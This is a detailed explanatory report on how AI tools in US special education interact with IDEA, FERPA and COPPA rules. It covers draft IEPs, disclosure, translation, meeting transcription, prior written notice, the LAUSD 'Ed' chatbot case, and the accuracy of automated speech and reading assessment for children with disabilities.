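Not every procedural mistake gives parents a remedy. Special Education Action's *What is Predetermination?* quotes the statute, which lets a hearing officer find a denial of FAPE if the mistake "significantly impeded" the parents' opportunity to participate. In *Deal*, the court found that the mistake had significantly impeded the parents' opportunity to participate.

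In comments published with the current IDEA rules (Federal Register, 2006), the Education Department declined requests to make schools send parents a draft IEP before the meeting. It said it did not encourage drafts, particularly if they would inhibit a full discussion. According to the department, a school that writes one anyway should give the parents a copy beforehand and make clear at the start of the meeting that the services are preliminary recommendations. The school must not complete the final IEP before the meeting.

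### Three ways to bring an AI draft to a meeting

Suppose Tessa's teacher emails her parents an AI draft a week before the annual meeting, with "draft" on every page. It proposes three sessions a week with the reading specialist instead of four. The teacher has followed the department's advice, but the label doesn't show whether the team has an open mind. If Tessa's father brings evidence that she needs a fifth session, the team must be able to consider it. If the district has told staff never to go above three, the decision is predetermined even though the document is labeled a draft.

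If a district sets up its drafting tool to suggest only services it already offers, the software could hide a policy of refusing others. Nobody at the meeting would have to refuse a missing option, because it would never come up. In *Deal*, the district suggested that it could invest in one autism program and use only that, and the court said the district could not do so without fully considering each child's needs. The same reasoning applies to a district that buys an AI reading tutor and writes it into every reading plan.

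Suppose the teacher generates the plan the night before, saves it as final and hands Tessa's mother the signature page. This breaks the department's rule against finished plans, as it would if the teacher had typed every word herself. AI makes the mistake easier to make by accident, since a chatbot's first draft fills every box and reads like a final version. The signature page may also mislead, because federal law does not require a parent's consent to an annual IEP, and on some forms a signature only shows that the parent attended. The teacher can still correct this by reopening the plan and going through it with the parents. If she won't, and they had wanted to argue for the fourth session, they have a strong complaint. If they had nothing to add, a hearing officer might find a violation but no denial of FAPE.

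A draft that the teacher can't explain is a harder case. Tessa's mother asks why the plan drops a session, and the teacher admits that the software suggested it and she doesn't know why. The teacher is willing to change the plan, so this isn't predetermination. But the mother can't challenge the reason for the cut if nobody can tell her what it is. The team member who interprets test results should be able to say whether Tessa's results support three sessions. If they don't, the team should restore the fourth. If the team keeps the cut only because the software proposed it, nobody in the room has made the decision. The parents would then have to persuade a hearing officer that an unexplained proposal impeded their participation as badly as a fixed one. *Deal* helps them only partly, because the staff in that case knew why they were refusing.

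### Whether a school must disclose that it used AI

No federal special education rule expressly requires schools to disclose that a chatbot helped draft an IEP. The notice of the meeting must cover its purpose, time, place and participants, and in 2006 the department turned down several requests to add to that list. No rule requires teachers to disclose that a goal came from a drop-down menu, either. The requirement to give parents "all information relevant to the activity" does not apply to an annual IEP, because an annual IEP does not need parental consent.

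The informed consent requirement applies to an initial evaluation, and a separate rule requires the district to describe its proposed evaluation procedures. If software will record a student named Tessa reading and count her errors, her mother can hardly give informed consent without knowing that. Her mother might want to mention that Tessa mumbles when she is nervous, which a psychologist would notice but a speech recognizer might score as mistakes.

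The argument for telling parents that AI helped draft a plan is that their participation must be meaningful. A parent who reads "Tessa becomes anxious in noisy rooms" assumes that a teacher saw it happen. If she knows that software wrote the sentence, she can ask whether anyone did. This is a good reason to tell her, but a court would have to stretch *Deal* to require it, because the district in that case refused to listen, and a school can listen carefully without ever mentioning ChatGPT. Existing rules therefore support a duty to explain AI's part in an evaluation much more strongly than a duty to disclose its use in drafting. A school that denied using AI when a parent asked would be in a far weaker position than one that never mentioned it.

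The guidance from the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce says only that families "should be informed". This is advice, so it does not settle whether parents must be told, even in Ohio. According to Blad, Georgia's guidance warns that a parent might see AI-written goals as "disconnected from the individual needs" of the child. Blad also found that state guidance mostly dealt with students' use of AI, not teachers'.

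Coleman and Waterfield, who compared teachers' goals with ChatGPT's, have proposed a stricter standard. They would have educators tell parents, students and the rest of the team about the AI, mark the text it generated and document their edits. Marking the text becomes difficult once a teacher has rewritten half of each sentence. Parents might learn more from a short explanation at the top of the draft:

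> I used the district's drafting software to turn the reading specialist's results into goals. I checked the numbers against her report and rewrote the second goal. The software also suggested dropping a session, and I'd like us to discuss that.

A line in the student handbook saying that the district "may use AI" would tell them none of this.

### What parents think

Laird and colleagues found that 64% of 336 parents of a child with an IEP or Section 504 plan thought AI that "helps special education teachers with developing or informing" the plans was a good idea. That wording could cover anything from tidying a paragraph to drafting every page, so the result doesn't show that parents approve of AI writing a plan in full. The survey item also didn't specify whether the teacher would check the draft or tell the parents about it.

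The survey also left out families of elementary students. For this result, sampling error alone would be about five percentage points either way if the sample were a simple random one.

Parents are warier when asked about data or choice. In the same survey, 73% of the parents whose children had plans were concerned about student privacy. Among all parents, 72% thought they should be able to opt their child out of AI tools in class before teachers use them, compared with 43% of teachers. In the PDK poll, a long-running national survey, nearly 7 in 10 parents opposed giving AI software access to student data (Education Week, 2025). An individualized draft depends on such data, so some parents probably support AI help without having considered what it requires.

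In a poll of 1,511 public school parents, 8 in 10 wanted more guardrails on AI for their children (Vilcarino, 2026, *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*), though the poll was not about special education. Many parents also use AI themselves to write to the school and learn about their rights (Legg, *Artificial Intelligence and the IEP Process*).

### AI translation

AI translation could be the most useful of these tools for a parent with limited English. Ohio's guidance suggests using AI to put special education terms into plain language and translate them into other languages. A school could send a Spanish draft the same afternoon as the English one, which would give the parent time to prepare.

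IDEA doesn't mention machine translation. It requires schools to ensure that parents understand the meeting and entitles parents to a free copy of the IEP, but the rule on copies doesn't specify a language. Some states are more specific about interpreters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 23* requires districts to arrange and pay for a "qualified interpreter", a term that is hard to read as including an app. The Washington State Legislature requires schools to tell parents in advance, in their own language, that interpretation and translation are free. *Tips for Working with Interpreters* quotes 2015 federal guidance that told schools to use "appropriate and competent" people and not to rely on students, siblings, friends or untrained staff.

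Translation errors are especially hard for parents to catch. A mother who reads only Spanish cannot check a translation against the English, as a teacher can check an AI draft against the student's file. If "accommodations" comes out as *alojamiento*, meaning lodging, she will know that something is wrong. But if "up to four sessions a week" becomes "four sessions a week", she will have no reason to question it, and she may agree to a plan that guarantees less than she thinks.

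Someone fluent in both languages should compare the translation with the original before the school relies on it, starting with the services, the numbers and anything the parent has to sign. At the meeting, a translation app may be good enough for greetings or setting a date, but a discussion about whether a child should change schools needs an interpreter who can stop and ask what somebody meant.

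### Recording and AI note-taking

AI note-takers transcribe meetings and often summarize them. Ohio's guidance lists transcription as a possible use of AI, on the grounds that it lets team members concentrate on the discussion.

IDEA has no rule on recording IEP meetings. The Maryland State Department of Education explains that the federal special education office lets each state require, prohibit or limit it. A ban must allow exceptions. OSSE (2011), the District of Columbia's education agency, cites a 1991 federal memorandum under which parents must be allowed to record if they need to in order to understand the meeting. The Nebraska Department of Education's *IEP Meetings* (2017) adds that any recording policy must apply uniformly.

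Within those limits, local rules differ widely:

- In Maryland, a district with no written policy limiting recording must permit it, according to the Maryland State Department of Education.
- In Michigan, Blissfield Community Schools' *Recording of District Meetings* (2024) bars parents from recording unless they need to do so to understand the process. If a parent does record, the district may too.
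- One Wisconsin district's policy, *Recording of IEP Team Meetings*, requires every participant to consent before a parent can record. If the recording goes ahead, the district makes its own and keeps it as a student record.

The Wisconsin policy offers another accommodation to a parent whose own disability makes a recording necessary, but that clause doesn't mention a parent with limited English, who might need one just as much.

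Whether a school can record a meeting without a parent's consent also depends on state law, according to Understood's *Legal FAQs about IEP meetings*. Some states require everyone in a private conversation to agree to being recorded. Understood adds that parents can record the meeting if the school does.

These policies were clearly written with tape recorders and phones in mind, but the safer course is to treat an AI note-taker as a recording device too, ask everyone before switching it on, and give parents the same transcript that staff receive. A district might argue that a note-taker isn't recording if it transcribes live and deletes the audio. That is a poor argument to make to a parent who has just had to put her phone away, because the district would still leave with a nearly word-for-word account that she doesn't have.

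Parents also need to see the summary soon after the meeting. If Tessa's mother asked about the effects of the school dropping a session, but the summary records her as agreeing to drop it, she should be able to correct it while everyone still remembers what she said.

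## Documentation: what must a school record, explain and protect?

Special education law requires schools to record what they found and did, explain certain decisions to parents in writing, and protect children's information from people who aren't authorized to see it. Tessa's mother can correct a meeting summary only if the school shows it to her, and she can contest a plan to cut a session only if someone tells her the reason. These duties are separate, so a district could keep excellent records of a boy's speech therapy and still break the law by ending the therapy without explanation, or by letting staff paste the records into a chatbot the district has no contract with.

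### Records of progress

The main records are the evaluation report, the IEP and the progress reports. The district must give parents a free copy of the evaluation report. Federal rules don't prescribe a format for progress reports, so a teacher can attach a chart from an AI dashboard.

The chart still has to use the measure specified in the IEP. Tessa's fluency goal is to go from 84 to 110 words read correctly per minute. Her parents can't judge her progress toward that goal from a dashboard that puts her at "Level 14." A useful entry gives the date, the passage, the score, and who or what did the scoring.

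It should also give the software version. Suppose a speech recognizer wrongly marks ten of Tessa's correct words as errors in September, so it reports 74 instead of 84. The vendor improves the software over the winter, and in January it wrongly marks only three. Even if Tessa reads exactly as well as before, her score rises to 81, a gain equal to about eight weeks of the growth in her goal. If the school kept the September recording, it can run it through the new version and find the mistake.

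### Prior written notice

The duty to explain comes from the federal rule on prior written notice, eCFR's *Prior notice by the public agency; content of notice*. A school must give parents this notice a reasonable time before it changes a child's identification, evaluation, placement or FAPE, and also when it refuses a change. The rule doesn't specify a number of days. The notice normally comes after the IEP meeting and before the change takes effect. If a school sent it before the meeting and announced a settled decision, the parents would have good evidence of predetermination.

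Omar is an invented third-grader who gets two half-hour speech therapy sessions a week, along with special teaching in reading. His IEP goal is to say the *r* sound correctly 80% of the time in conversation. Between sessions he practices on an app, and in January its AI dashboard shows the goal as mastered. The school proposes to stop the therapy. That would change Omar's FAPE, so his father must get a notice with seven things in it. (If speech therapy were Omar's only special education, stopping it would end his eligibility too, and the district would generally have to evaluate him first.)

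| What the notice must contain | What that means for Omar |
|---|---|
| The action the school proposes or refuses | Ending two half-hour sessions a week, preferably with the date |
| Why | The evidence that he no longer needs the therapy |
| Each evaluation procedure, assessment, record or report the school used as a basis | The dashboard report, what it scored and when, and any notes or tests from the therapist |
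| A statement of the parents' legal protections, and how to get a full description | Usually standard wording |
| Where parents can get help understanding the rules | Usually contact details for a parent center |
| Other options the IEP team considered, and why it rejected them | Perhaps one session a week, or a month's trial without therapy |
| Other relevant factors | Perhaps that the school's therapist is leaving, if that influenced the proposal |

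Wrightslaw's *Prior Written Notice Under Part B of the IDEA* reproduces a model form with a space for each item. A busy school might fill in the space for reasons like this:

> Omar has met his speech goal based on AI progress data and no longer requires services.

This does not satisfy the rule. It states a conclusion without the facts behind it, and "AI progress data" doesn't describe any particular record. Omar's father can't tell what the app measured or whether the therapist agrees. The following sentence would satisfy the requirements to describe the action, the reason and the records, assuming the school relied on nothing else:

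> We propose to end Omar's two weekly speech sessions on March 2 because software in his practice app scored 46 of the 50 single words he recorded in January (92%) as correct. But his therapist last checked his conversation in October and found 60% correct.

It would also reveal a bad decision. Omar's goal was about conversation, and the only evidence on conversation suggests he hasn't met it. The notice rule makes the school disclose its reasons, but the FAPE standard governs whether they are good enough. Disclosure still helps Omar's father, who now only has to compare the sentence with the IEP. A principal who had to sign that sentence would probably first ask the therapist to listen to Omar for ten minutes.

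The notice rule comes close to requiring a school to disclose AI use when it bases a decision on AI output. Omar's school must describe the dashboard report. The rule is better read as meaning that the description should say software did the scoring, because the father would otherwise assume the therapist did. A district might argue that naming the app is enough, since the rule never mentions AI. The school would not need to mention a chatbot that only tidied the notice's grammar, because nobody based the decision on it.

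If a chatbot drafts the whole notice, staff should check the rejected options most carefully. A language model given only the decision can easily produce two plausible alternatives and sensible reasons for rejecting them, none of which the team discussed. The notice would then be a false record of the meeting. The school must also write the notice in language the general public can understand, which rules out phrases like "Phoneme mastery index: 0.92", and provide it in the parent's native language unless that is clearly not feasible.

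### Can parents inspect prompts, logs and drafts?

Omar's father needs the records behind the school's explanation to check it. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal student privacy law, lets parents inspect their child's education records and limits who else can see them. Education records are those that directly relate to a student and that the school, or a party acting for it, maintains. IDEA uses the same definition and requires the school to provide access without unnecessary delay, before any IEP meeting or hearing, and within 45 days at most.

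No court or federal agency appears to have decided whether prompts, chat logs and discarded AI drafts are education records. A prompt about Omar's speech clearly relates to Omar, so the dispute would be about whether the school "maintains" it.

A district could cite two precedents to argue that chat logs are not education records. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that papers students grade for one another are not education records at that stage. The Court associated the word "maintain" with a school's filing cabinet or a permanent secure database. In *S.A. v. Tulare County Office of Education* (2009), a federal judge in California applied the same reasoning when parents requested every email about their son, and held that only the emails in his file were education records. A district could say that a chat log is like an email, which staff write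 to get something done and rarely look at again.

Parents can reply that many AI products automatically save every chat in an account that the district controls and can search years later. Such an account is much more like a permanent database than a quiz that students pass between desks. A vendor that stores the logs under a contract is also acting for the school. But email servers save messages automatically too, and that did not persuade the judge in *Tulare*.

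FERPA also exempts notes that a staff member keeps as a private memory aid and shares only with a temporary substitute. According to guidance from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, an AI meeting summary can be either one of these "sole possession" records or an education record, depending on its use. This is one university's view, but the distinction makes sense for schools too. A summary that a teacher circulates to the IEP team is no longer a private note. A teacher's chat log fits the exemption poorly even if she never shares it, because the chatbot company has a copy and she used the chatbot for writing rather than as a memory aid.

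Parents have the strongest claim to AI scores. Once a score goes into Omar's progress report, it is an education record, and the recordings that the vendor stores under his name very probably are too. In its comments on the 2006 IDEA rules, the Education Department said that a question booklet is not an education record if it is separate from the student's answers and doesn't identify the student, but that schools must answer reasonable requests to explain the records they do hold. By the same logic, Omar's father could see the scores and ask how the app produced them, but he couldn't demand its source code.

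It is less clear whether parents can inspect prompts and chat logs. Their case is stronger if staff put the log in the student's file or relied on it for a decision. Parents have the weakest claim to discarded drafts, because there is nothing to inspect if a teacher deletes a draft before anyone asks for it. If the draft is an education record, FERPA forbids the school to destroy it while a parent's request to see it is pending. State records laws may require schools to keep more.

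A sensible policy would be to save any AI output that staff relied on, together with the input and their corrections, in the student's file, and to delete the rest on a published schedule. Keeping every chat would give parents more to check but also give hackers more sensitive material to steal. Teachers should also use a separate chat for each child. If Omar's teacher pastes notes on six students into one chat, his father is allowed to see only the parts about Omar, so someone will have to black out the rest.

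### When a school may give records to a vendor

FERPA generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses identifiable information from education records. Schools that buy AI tools usually rely on the school-official exception, which lets them treat an outside company like their own staff if:

- the company performs a service that the school would otherwise use employees for
- the school directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records
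- the company uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and doesn't pass them on without authorization
- the company meets the criteria in the school's annual FERPA notice for a school official with a legitimate educational interest in the records

IDEA's confidentiality rules permit disclosures that FERPA allows, but they add duties. The district must protect student information at every stage, from collection to destruction, make one official responsible for its confidentiality, and train everyone who collects or uses it. It must also log who gets access to special education records, when and why. FERPA doesn't require schools to log access by school officials, but IDEA exempts only parents and authorized employees. So on its face, IDEA requires the district to log a vendor's access even when FERPA treats the vendor as a school official.

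A teacher's personal chatbot account is very unlikely to meet the conditions. If she pastes Omar's evaluation into it, the company's standard terms apply, and the district cannot make the company delete the file. Switching off the setting that lets the company train on her chats helps, but it doesn't give the district control. The davidpblross blog post *What Educators Need to Know About FERPA, Public Records, and AI Privacy* points out that companies may keep chats under their own policies and that a judge can order them to preserve logs for a lawsuit. Many teachers may not know this. Education Week reported that only 22% of the teachers in CDT's 2025 survey had received any training or guidance on AI's risks.

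FERPA gives families weak remedies. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that individuals cannot sue to enforce the law's disclosure rules. The Education Department can withhold federal money from a school. It can also forbid the school, for at least five years, to give access to records to a company that has improperly passed them on.

### The children's privacy rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) puts duties on companies rather than schools. It covers companies that run websites or online services directed to children under 13, or that know they are collecting personal information from children under 13. These companies must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's information, and must let parents review and delete it.

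The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces COPPA and amended its rule in 2025. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes (FTC, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, 2025). Personal information now includes biometric identifiers that software can use to recognize someone. Companies need a written retention policy and cannot keep children's information indefinitely. They also need separate parental consent before giving it to another company to train AI (Data Protection Report, 2025).

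The FTC had also proposed rules on schools, but held them back to avoid conflicting with FERPA changes that the Education Department was planning. The FTC's older guidance still applies. Under that guidance, a school can consent on parents' behalf when a company collects information for the school's use and benefit "and for no other commercial purpose". If the maker of Omar's app wants to use his recordings to develop a product for somebody else, it needs his father's consent. The school cannot consent at all if the company won't let it review and delete the students' information. The FTC recommends that schools or districts make these decisions, not individual teachers, and tells companies not to claim in their terms of service that the school is responsible for COPPA compliance.

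COPPA covers information that a company collects online from a child under 13, so it applies to Omar's recordings but not to what his teacher types about him. Tessa, now in seventh grade, will probably turn 13 and lose its protection during the year, although FERPA and IDEA will still cover her records.

### Why deleting a name may not be enough

Many teachers leave out the student's name when they use a chatbot, but that may not be enough to de-identify the student. FERPA lets schools release de-identified records without consent. Its definition of identifying information includes details that, in combination, would let a reasonable person in the school community identify the student with reasonable certainty, even without personal knowledge of the circumstances. IDEA's definition also includes a list of personal characteristics that would make a child identifiable.

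A rare disability can be enough to identify a student. If a condition affects one child in 10,000 and a student at a school of 300 has it, the chance that any of the other 299 also has it is about 3%, assuming that cases are independent. A prompt that gives the condition and the school therefore describes exactly one child about 97% of the time, and in a small town many people may know who that is. Even if the teacher doesn't type the school's name, her email address or the heading on an uploaded file may reveal it.

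Students with more common disabilities become identifiable as details accumulate. "A seventh-grade girl with dyslexia" might fit five students, but adding "who uses a wheelchair and moved here in October" probably narrows it to one.

TCEA advises teachers who write IEPs to leave any "combination of details specific enough to point to one child" out of AI prompts. It also says that anonymized prompts are enough for AI to produce a strong draft. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, since a plan that fits one child has to start from details about that child.

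Schools can avoid this by separating what the plan needs from what other people would recognize. Tessa may be the only student in her school who correctly reads 9 of 30 long words, but a neighbor who saw that score would not know it was hers. The neighbor would, however, recognize her diagnosis, a piece of equipment or a recent move. Removing those details and keeping the skill measurements protects Tessa fairly well, though not from someone who also has the school's test data.

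This won't work for a girl who has a rare condition and communicates through an eye-tracking device. Mentioning the device would identify her, and much of her plan is about using it. Her teacher should use a tool the district has vetted and contracted for, or write the parts about the device herself.

### Los Angeles Unified's "Ed" chatbot

A contract alone does not protect records either. In March 2024 Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, introduced Ed, a chatbot meant to answer questions from students and parents about grades, tests and attendance. The district had hired AllHere to build it for $6 million. Until then, the startup's main product had been text messages to reduce absences.

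According to *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024), the contract connected Ed to Welligent, the system that tracks students' special education services. It also called for Ed to "seamlessly integrate" with a central store of attendance, grades, test results, demographics and parents' contact details. The district said it processed the data internally before sending it to AllHere, with no direct integration with that store.

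Chris Whiteley, a senior director of software engineering whom AllHere laid off that April, warned the district, its inspector general and state officials about the product. He alleged that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, relevant or not, shared it unnecessarily with other companies, and sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad. Typing "Hello" was enough to bring up a student's grades and progress toward graduation. Whiteley also said that when a parent asked about one child's class schedule, Ed processed data on every child in the household, according to *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024).

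Whiteley had lost his job at AllHere, which is a reason for some caution about his allegations. But his allegation that the software processed data on foreign servers has better support than the others, because he gave reporters source code that showed it. The district replied that AllHere was not authorized to store student data outside the country without written consent. This doesn't answer his allegation, which was about processing rather than storage, and a contract can't show what the software did.

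The school-official exception might well have covered AllHere's arrangement with Los Angeles Unified as written. Answering families' questions is work that a district would otherwise give to employees, and the contract gave the district the rights to the chatbot and required AllHere to follow the district's security policies. If Whiteley is right, the case for the exception is weakest on legitimate interest and direct control. A chatbot doesn't need a girl's records to answer a question about her brother's schedule, and a district has little control over prompts if it doesn't know where they go.

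By mid-June 2024, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff. The district says it switched Ed off on June 14. Investigators from the inspector general's office interviewed Whiteley on July 2, the day after his allegations appeared in the press. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026).

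In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). The charges are about deceiving investors, not student data. Blume, Winton and Mejia (2026) report in *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* that she pleaded not guilty and that the district had paid AllHere $3 million.

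In February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, in an investigation related to AllHere. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned in June. In September the district blocked generative AI on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*). LA Local's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) attributes the block to a new policy on screen time, so it was not obviously a response to Ed.

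The criminal investigation may eventually explain what happened to the money, but families of students with disabilities still don't appear to have a public finding on whether their children's special education records went abroad. The district could have checked before launch by having a technician type "Hello" into a test account and read everything Ed sent to outside servers.

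## Valid assessment: does the tool measure the skill or the disability?

A district can document a test score carefully and keep it private, but the score can still be wrong. Testing specialists judge scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability means that a student would get about the same score on another day, on another version of the test or from another scorer. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using the score for a particular purpose, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Tessa's words-per-minute score is good evidence of how fluently she reads aloud but poor evidence of how well she understands science.

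A score can be reliable but invalid. Suppose a speech recognizer trained on adult voices marks Omar's *r* as wrong every time, even when he says it correctly. His scores will be consistent but useless to his therapist.

### The evaluation rules

The federal rules on evaluating a child for special education are in eCFR's *Evaluations and Reevaluations*. The district must:

- use a variety of assessment tools and strategies, and include information from the parents
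- not let any single measure be the sole criterion for the child's eligibility or program
- use technically sound instruments, and use each test only for purposes for which it is valid and reliable
- have trained and knowledgeable staff give the tests, following the producer's instructions
- avoid racial and cultural discrimination, and test in the language and form most likely to yield accurate results, unless that is clearly not feasible
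- assess every area related to the suspected disability

If a child has impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, the district must also choose and give tests so that the results reflect the child's ability rather than the impairment, unless the test is supposed to measure the impaired skill. Suppose Omar reads "rabbit" from a list and says "wabbit". A teacher who knows him counts the word as read correctly. Software that compares his sounds with the expected ones may count an error, so his reading score partly measures his speech. Counting the error would be right on a test of how he pronounces *r*.

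The rules set no minimum accuracy and don't define "technically sound". They also make the district responsible, not the vendor. A district that never asked for a product's error rates will struggle to show that the product was valid for any purpose.

A district could easily satisfy the ban on a single criterion, at least formally, by giving a child fluency, word-reading and vocabulary tests that all use the same speech recognizer. If the recognizer transcribes her speech incorrectly, all three scores fall, and the team may take their agreement as confirmation. A classroom observation or a conversation with her mother would be a much better check than another automated test.

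### An adaptive test and a boy with ADHD

Number 15 of the withdrawn examples from the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights concerns admission to a gifted program. The school uses an adaptive test that scores students partly on speed and gives harder questions to those who answer quickly and correctly. A boy with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) gets distracted and answers slowly, so the software gives him easier questions. His IEP includes extra time on tests, but the teacher believes it doesn't apply to this one, and the school turns him down.

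The evaluation rules offer his parents limited help because they govern evaluations for special education, and this was an admissions test. Even in an evaluation, the rule on impaired skills lists sensory, manual and speaking skills, but not attention. The civil rights office relied on Section 504 instead, and would have investigated whether the school had discriminated in admissions, denied the boy FAPE, or both.

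Extra time might not have raised his score. If the software times each answer, a longer limit for the whole test changes neither the speed penalty nor the choice of the next question. The school would have to switch off the speed scoring or use other evidence, such as an untimed test or his classwork. A timed paper test would also have penalized him, but he would have seen the hard questions. On the adaptive test he never reached them, so nobody can tell from his answers whether he could have solved them.

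The school could reasonably defend including quick thinking in its definition of giftedness if it showed that speed on this test predicts how students do in the program. Without that evidence, it has based its definition on a default setting in the software.

### A speech screener and the duty to find children

Districts can't just wait for parents to ask for help. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 34. Education § 34.300.111 Child find* reprints the child find duty, which requires states to ensure that schools identify, locate and evaluate all children with disabilities who need special education. The duty covers homeless children, migrant children, children in private schools, and children suspected of having a disability even though they are passing from grade to grade.

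In Example 19, a district buys an AI application to screen every student for speech and language disorders and stops consulting speech-language pathologists. The application wrongly flags English learners and misses several students who have disorders. If it hasn't flagged a child, the district refuses to evaluate her unless her parents pay for a private diagnosis. Parents complain, but the district changes nothing.

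To illustrate the effect of the refusal with made-up but plausible numbers, suppose the district screens 1,000 students, 10% of whom have a disorder. The screener flags 80% of the students who have a disorder (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Has a disorder | No disorder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
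| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flags are wrong because students without a disorder far outnumber those with one. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the screener classifies 89% of students correctly, but a screener that never flagged anybody would classify 90% correctly.

The 90 wrong flags take up time and cause worry, but a proper evaluation should correct them. The 20 misses are worse in this district because it refuses the evaluations that would reveal them. Although 97.6% of negative results are correct, a negative result is not good grounds for refusing an evaluation, because the tool misses one in five of the children with disorders, whom child find exists to reach. The district may refuse a parent's request for an evaluation if it has no reason to suspect a disability, but a mother's account of how her son talks at home can be a reason to suspect one.

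An overall error rate can also hide a higher error rate among English learners. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 students are English learners, and 180 of them have no disorder. The screener could wrongly flag 54 of those 180 (30%) but only 36 of the 720 other students without a disorder (5%). The total would still be 90 wrong flags, so the advertised specificity would still be 90%. IDEA forbids a team to find a child eligible if limited English is the determining factor. The evaluation should therefore keep the wrongly flagged English learners out of special education, provided that someone who understands second-language learning takes part.

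### How well software recognizes children and impaired speech

Many of these tools depend on speech recognition. Researchers usually report its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. For typical adult speech, current systems often have a rate below 5%.

For children, the word error rate depends heavily on the recording and the task. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, compared nine models on Dutch children. The best model had a word error rate of 5.5% on quiet recordings of children aged 7 to 11, but 70.4% on noisier recordings of third-graders who were still learning to read. Noise explains only part of the difference, because the third-graders also had worse microphones and mostly read single words, which they often broke up or spelled out. But recordings of struggling readers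 tested in a busy classroom would be much more like the second set.

Some classroom results are better. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews two preschool studies in which the word error rates for children were 15% and 18%, not far above the 12% to 15% for adults in the same rooms. These results give some hope for software that transcribes child speech, but getting about one word in six wrong is still a lot on a test.

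Speech recognition tends to be less accurate for the children whom schools most need to assess. In *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a system on recordings of a standard autism assessment, in which an examiner plays and talks with a child. Its error rate, which also counts words credited to the wrong speaker, was 8.4% for adults and 35.0% for children. Among children aged 8 and under, it was 33.3% for those with few autism-related behaviors and 42.0% for those with the most. An automatic measure of how much a child talks could therefore be least accurate for the children with the most autism-related behaviors.

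Dysarthria, slurred or slow speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles, is harder still for speech recognition. It affects up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy, according to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026). In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on eight speakers. The leading services got about 1% to 2% of words wrong for speakers with mild dysarthria, but every service got more than 51% wrong for severe dysarthria. Eight speakers are very few, and companies have since replaced several of the models, but the gap between mild and severe cases is too large to ignore. A product advertised as working with dysarthria could work for a student with a mild case and fail for one with a severe case.

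Recognition of impaired speech is improving. In a competition on impaired speech, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, roughly halved the official baseline's errors, from 15.3% of characters to 7.8%. The speakers whose speech an ordinary recognizer transcribed least accurately gained the most. But the error rate was 2.6% on sentences used in training and 6.4% on new ones, so buyers should ask whether a vendor tested its product on new sentences. Longer-term progress has also been uneven. According to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025), the lowest error rates fell between 2008 and 2023 by a factor of three for people with dysarthria and a factor of five for people without it, which increased the ratio between the two groups' error rates by about two-thirds.

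A general-purpose chatbot may be the wrong tool for detecting a speech disorder, which is a different task from transcribing words. *Multimodal LLMs are not all you need for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology* (Fürst, Steindl and Schäfer, 2026) compared specialized speech models with language models on recordings of children. It used the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect system. In telling disordered speech from typical speech, the best specialized model scored 0.956 and the best language model 0.535, although the language models were older. Even the specialized model scored only 0.354 at naming the symptom, such as leaving sounds out. Fürst and colleagues suspect that language models turn disordered speech into ordinary words. This would help a student dictate an essay, but it would ruin a speech test by erasing the errors.

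The score of 0.956 also comes from a collection in which nearly half of the recordings were of disordered speech, while about 5% of children have a speech sound disorder. If the model were right about 95.6% of children with a disorder and 95.6% of those without one, it would find 48 of the 50 affected children among 1,000 students and wrongly flag 42 others. It would be an excellent screener, but nearly half of the children it flagged would not have a disorder.

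### Reading tests that software scores

The most useful study for schools is *Speech Enabled Reading Fluency Assessment* (van der Velde, Harmsen and colleagues, 2025), which gave an automatically scored reading test to 653 Dutch children in second and third grade. The test's reliability was 0.96 or higher, where 1 is perfect. But of the individual words it marked as misread, the people giving the test judged only 31% to be misread. It marked as wrong about 4,500 of the 14,533 words they judged correct.

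The software did better on passages, where it caught 76% of the misread words and accepted 86% of the correct ones. Its agreement with human transcribers was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The two transcribers' agreement with each other was 0.59, so by this measure the software was nearly as good as a second person, though the 0.59 comes from just three recordings.

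It could still seriously distort an individual score. At its average error rates, it would mark as correct about 72 of the 84 words that Tessa reads correctly in a minute, along with about two of her eight mistakes. Her score would be 74, which would set her baseline ten words too low.

Such a test can be very reliable if the software undercounts every child's words by roughly the same share, because the children then stay in roughly the same order. The scores in this study predicted moderately well which children were weak, average or strong readers on established Dutch tests. A teacher could reasonably use them to form reading groups, but not to count Tessa's words toward a goal. A child whose words the software misrecognizes more often than her classmates' would also drop in the order. Van der Velde and colleagues advised against using the test in high-stakes settings for now.

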